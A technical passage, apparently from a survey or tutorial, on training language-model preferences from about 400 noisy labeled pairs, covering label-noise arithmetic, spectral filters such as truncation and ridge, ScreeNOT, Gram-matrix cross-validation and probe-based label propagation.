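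Agreement between different people is often lower still. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators gave each sample one of four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples and all three differed on 8.29%, so two annotators picked at random agree about 57% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, and found clear disagreement about the better response in 24% of examples.

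Labels from different language models agree more than labels from different people, but that doesn't make them correct. In *TaP*, model annotators agreed on more than 90% of samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, GPT-5.2 predicted only 58.1% of users' choices, even when shown the notes about the user. It was also far more likely than users to choose the answers that used the notes.

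Wrong labels make differences between settings harder to see. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of held-out labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores

$$\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)\,a$$

on average. At $\epsilon=0.2$, an improvement from 70% to 75% raises the score only from 62% to 65%.

The same formula shows that a model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its score of 72.8% as approaching the 73.9% consistency of strong preferences. But a perfect model of the stable preference would match 85% of those choices, because only the user's answer would be noisy, whereas both answers are noisy when a comparison is repeated.

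When training averages the pairs, as the first DPO step does, $n$ pairs with error rate $\epsilon$ are worth about $n(1-2\epsilon)^2$ clean ones. So 400 pairs with 20% errors are worth 144. Using the same 400 labels on 133 pairs, with a majority vote of three on each, would be worth only about 84. Labeling new pairs is therefore usually better than relabeling old ones, though relabeling 50 or 100 pairs gives a useful estimate of the noise.

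### When eigenvalues cluster near the threshold

Truncation can be sensitive to the threshold. Kim and colleagues give an example of two almost identical noiseless problems. In both, one direction holds all the signal and has an eigenvalue of twice the threshold $\rho$. The eigenvalues of the other directions are slightly above $\rho$ in one problem and slightly below it in the other, by a fraction $\epsilon$ of less than 5%.

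If the other eigenvalues are just above the threshold, PCR keeps every direction and fits the data exactly, so its error is zero. If they are just below, PCR keeps only the leading sample component. Chance correlations tilt that component slightly away from the true direction, leaving an error of order $\epsilon^2\rho$. This example needs more than 400 samples, probably many more, for the group near the threshold to contain even one direction.

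At 400 pairs, sampling error in the eigenvalues is a more practical concern. If the features are Gaussian, the sample eigenvalue of an isolated direction varies by about $\sqrt{2/400}$, or 7%, from one dataset to the next. If the true eigenvalue is 5% above the threshold, truncation will drop that direction in about a quarter of datasets. If the direction carries a signal of 0.1 and the noise variance is 1, dropping it adds 0.1 to the error in the fixed-design formula, while keeping it adds 0.0025.

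Ridge changes smoothly. If its penalty equals the threshold, it keeps 51% of a direction whose eigenvalue is 5% above the penalty and 49% of one whose eigenvalue is 5% below. Its error from this direction is about 0.024 in both cases. Truncation's average error is close to that, at 0.027, but its result in any one case is either very good or bad.

When eigenvalues cluster closely together, their sample components are nearly arbitrary mixtures of the true directions, so a cutoff inside the cluster keeps an arbitrary part of the signal. Keeping or dropping the whole cluster is safer, and if the spectrum has no clear gap, ridge or early stopping is safer than truncation.

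### Scree plots and ScreeNOT

The traditional way to choose the number of components is the scree plot, which Cattell proposed in 1966. It shows the singular values in descending order, and the analyst looks for an elbow where a steep drop levels off. Uppaal and colleagues call this method highly subjective and inaccurate in high dimensions.

*ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) uses a formula to choose the singular value cutoff that an analyst would otherwise choose by eye. It assumes that the data matrix is an unknown low-rank matrix plus noise, which may be correlated. The user provides the singular values, the size of the matrix and an upper limit $k$ on the rank. ScreeNOT sets aside the top $k$ singular values, since they may contain signal, and uses the next ones to estimate what noise alone would have produced in their place. It then computes the cutoff that brings the truncated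 matrix closest to the unknown low-rank one.

The best number of components can be smaller than the true rank. In one example from Donoho and colleagues, the true matrix has singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the noise is a 500 × 500 matrix. Keeping three components, as ScreeNOT did, gives the lowest error, because the estimate of the fourth would add more noise than signal.

Uppaal and colleagues used ScreeNOT on 50 pairs with an upper limit of 10 components per layer. It usually selected two or three, and occasionally four or five. They treated the result only as a way to narrow the search, because ScreeNOT is designed to reconstruct the matrix, not to find toxic directions.

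Preference regression has the same mismatch. ScreeNOT doesn't use the labels, so it will keep a strong length direction whether or not annotators cared about length. A program computes the gradient features exactly, so the noise ScreeNOT removes from them is variation peculiar to a few pairs, which might include a rare but real preference. The theory also assumes a matrix with dimensions of comparable size. A 400 × 4,096 table of activation differences fits that assumption much better than a table of gradient features with seven billion columns.

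### A procedure for 400 pairs

In the linear approximation, a developer can compare filters without training the language model at all. Everything needed is in the Gram matrix, a 400 × 400 table of inner products between gradient features:

$$K_{ij}=\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle$$

The full features would take terabytes to store, but LoRA features give roughly the same table up to a scale factor. At rank 16 on 224 square matrices of width 4,096, the LoRA features for all 400 pairs fit in 12 gigabytes.

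The developer should first check the diagonal of $K$. Long responses tend to have large gradients, and if a few pairs dominate the diagonal, the top components will mostly describe those pairs. Rescaling the features can fix this. The developer should not subtract the average feature, because it contains much of the information in the labels.

The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of $K/400$. A few large eigenvalues followed by a gap make truncation plausible, while a smooth decline favors ridge or early stopping. But the spectrum alone doesn't show which eigenvectors the preference lies along.

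To see which components carry signal, let $q_i$ be the unit eigenvectors of $K$, and let $y$ be a vector of 400 ones, since every pair has the same target margin. The squared projections $(q_i^\top y)^2$ add up to 400, and each averages 1 if the labels are random. Suppose the top three are 60, 25 and 12, and the other 397 average 0.76. Then the top three components clearly carry signal, and the noise variance is at most about 0.76.

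Under the fixed-design formula, a component is worth keeping if its expected squared projection exceeds twice the noise variance. Applying this rule to each component separately would be a mistake, because with random labels about 63 of the 400 would pass by chance. It is better to add components in order of strength and use cross-validation to choose how many to keep.

In each fold, the developer computes the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and eigenvectors $q_i$ of the Gram matrix for the $n=320$ training pairs. If $k_*$ lists the inner products between a held-out pair and the training pairs, its predicted margin is

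$$\hat m_*=\sum_i\frac{g(\mu_i/n)}{\mu_i}\,(k_*^\top q_i)(q_i^\top y)$$

where $g$ is any spectral filter. One decomposition per fold serves every threshold, penalty and stopping time, so a whole grid takes seconds. Doing the same with real DPO runs would take 50 runs for ten settings and five folds.

Accuracy is a coarse score because it ignores the size of each margin. In Schneider and colleagues' data, tuning on log loss led to overtuning slightly more often than tuning on accuracy did, but the relative loss from overtuning was less than half as large. Both scores are therefore worth checking.

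| Cross-validated result | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Best with a few components, worse with more | Truncation, with the cut at a gap in the spectrum |
| Keeps improving over many components | Ridge or early stopping |
| Truncation and ridge within about 2 points | Whichever is easier to carry out |
| No filter clearly above 50% | More pairs, or directions from another source |

For the last row, a score at chance level has a standard error of 2.5 points with 400 pairs, so a best score of 55% from a search over 20 settings is weak evidence that the chosen setting does better than chance.

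The developer then turns the chosen filter into an update. For truncation and ridge, the update is a weighted sum of gradient features, which the developer can add directly to the model's weights. For early stopping, the chosen time gives the number of gradient-descent steps, but it doesn't convert reliably to a number of Adam steps. In either case, the real margins on held-out pairs should be close to the predicted ones. If they aren't, the update is too large for the linear approximation. The developer also needs to read or score newly generated answers, because good margins on held-out pairs don't guarantee good output.

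### Labeling more pairs with a probe

Another option is to make the dataset larger. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) starts with 500 labeled pairs and trains a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations, to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe uses the activations at the last token of each response, taken from three layers near the middle of the model. It then labels up to 50,000 new pairs for ordinary preference training with LoRA.

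They compared this with DPO on the 500 original pairs alone, using HH-RLHF. Another language model judged the answers to 500 prompts and called between 24% and 42% of the comparisons ties:

| Model | Probe labels win | 500 original labels win | Probe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | 11.0 |
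| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 |

The difference between the two win rates has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so only the results for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B are clear. When Galatolo and Beloucif gave the direct method more original labels, it overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 labels.

The new labels add no information about what people prefer, since the probe derives all of them from the same 500 pairs. The extra pairs do show the model a wider range of responses, and they allow a much longer run without repetition. With the same number of passes, 50,000 pairs give 100 times as many steps as 500, so some of the advantage may come from undertraining in the direct runs. Training on the 500 pairs with more passes or a higher learning rate would help to show how much.

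The probe agreed with only 57% to 62% of the HH-RLHF labels. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling, because annotators agree with each other on about 63% of pairs. But if annotators share one preference and err independently, 63% agreement means that about 25% of labels are wrong. A perfect probe would then score about 75%, and a probe that scores 60% would identify the preferred response about 70% of the time.

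Having few parameters did not always help. On the same 500 labels, a LoRA classifier with far more parameters than the probe scored 1 and 5 points below it on two datasets but 10 points above it on a third, Nectar.

The probe's mistakes are systematic, so they don't average out over 50,000 pairs as random errors would. DPO with probe labels lost to DPO with 50,000 original labels for every model on HH-RLHF. Label smoothing narrowed the gap. It treats each label as wrong with probability $s$, which gives DPO a finite target margin of

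$$\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

or 1.1 at $s=0.25$. For Qwen 3 0.6B, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.4 cut losses from 63% to 33%. But wins rose only from 17% to 25%, and most of the change was in ties, as one would expect if smoothing mainly made the update smaller.

A comparison with random labels casts doubt on Galatolo and Beloucif's description of IPO as the method most robust to the probe's errors. They base it on IPO with probe labels often matching or beating IPO with original labels. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO with probe labels lost to IPO with random labels for most models, and for Qwen 3 14B on Nectar it lost 85% of comparisons. Random labels largely cancel out, so training on them should leave a model near its starting point. The likelier explanation is that these IPO runs moved the models too far, whether they used probe or original labels.

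A team whose criterion departs from mainstream preferences might do better to train its probe on the pretrained model, even if it ultimately trains the aligned model. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, preferred and rejected responses had distinct average activations in a pretrained Llama model, but the difference was much smaller in the aligned version.
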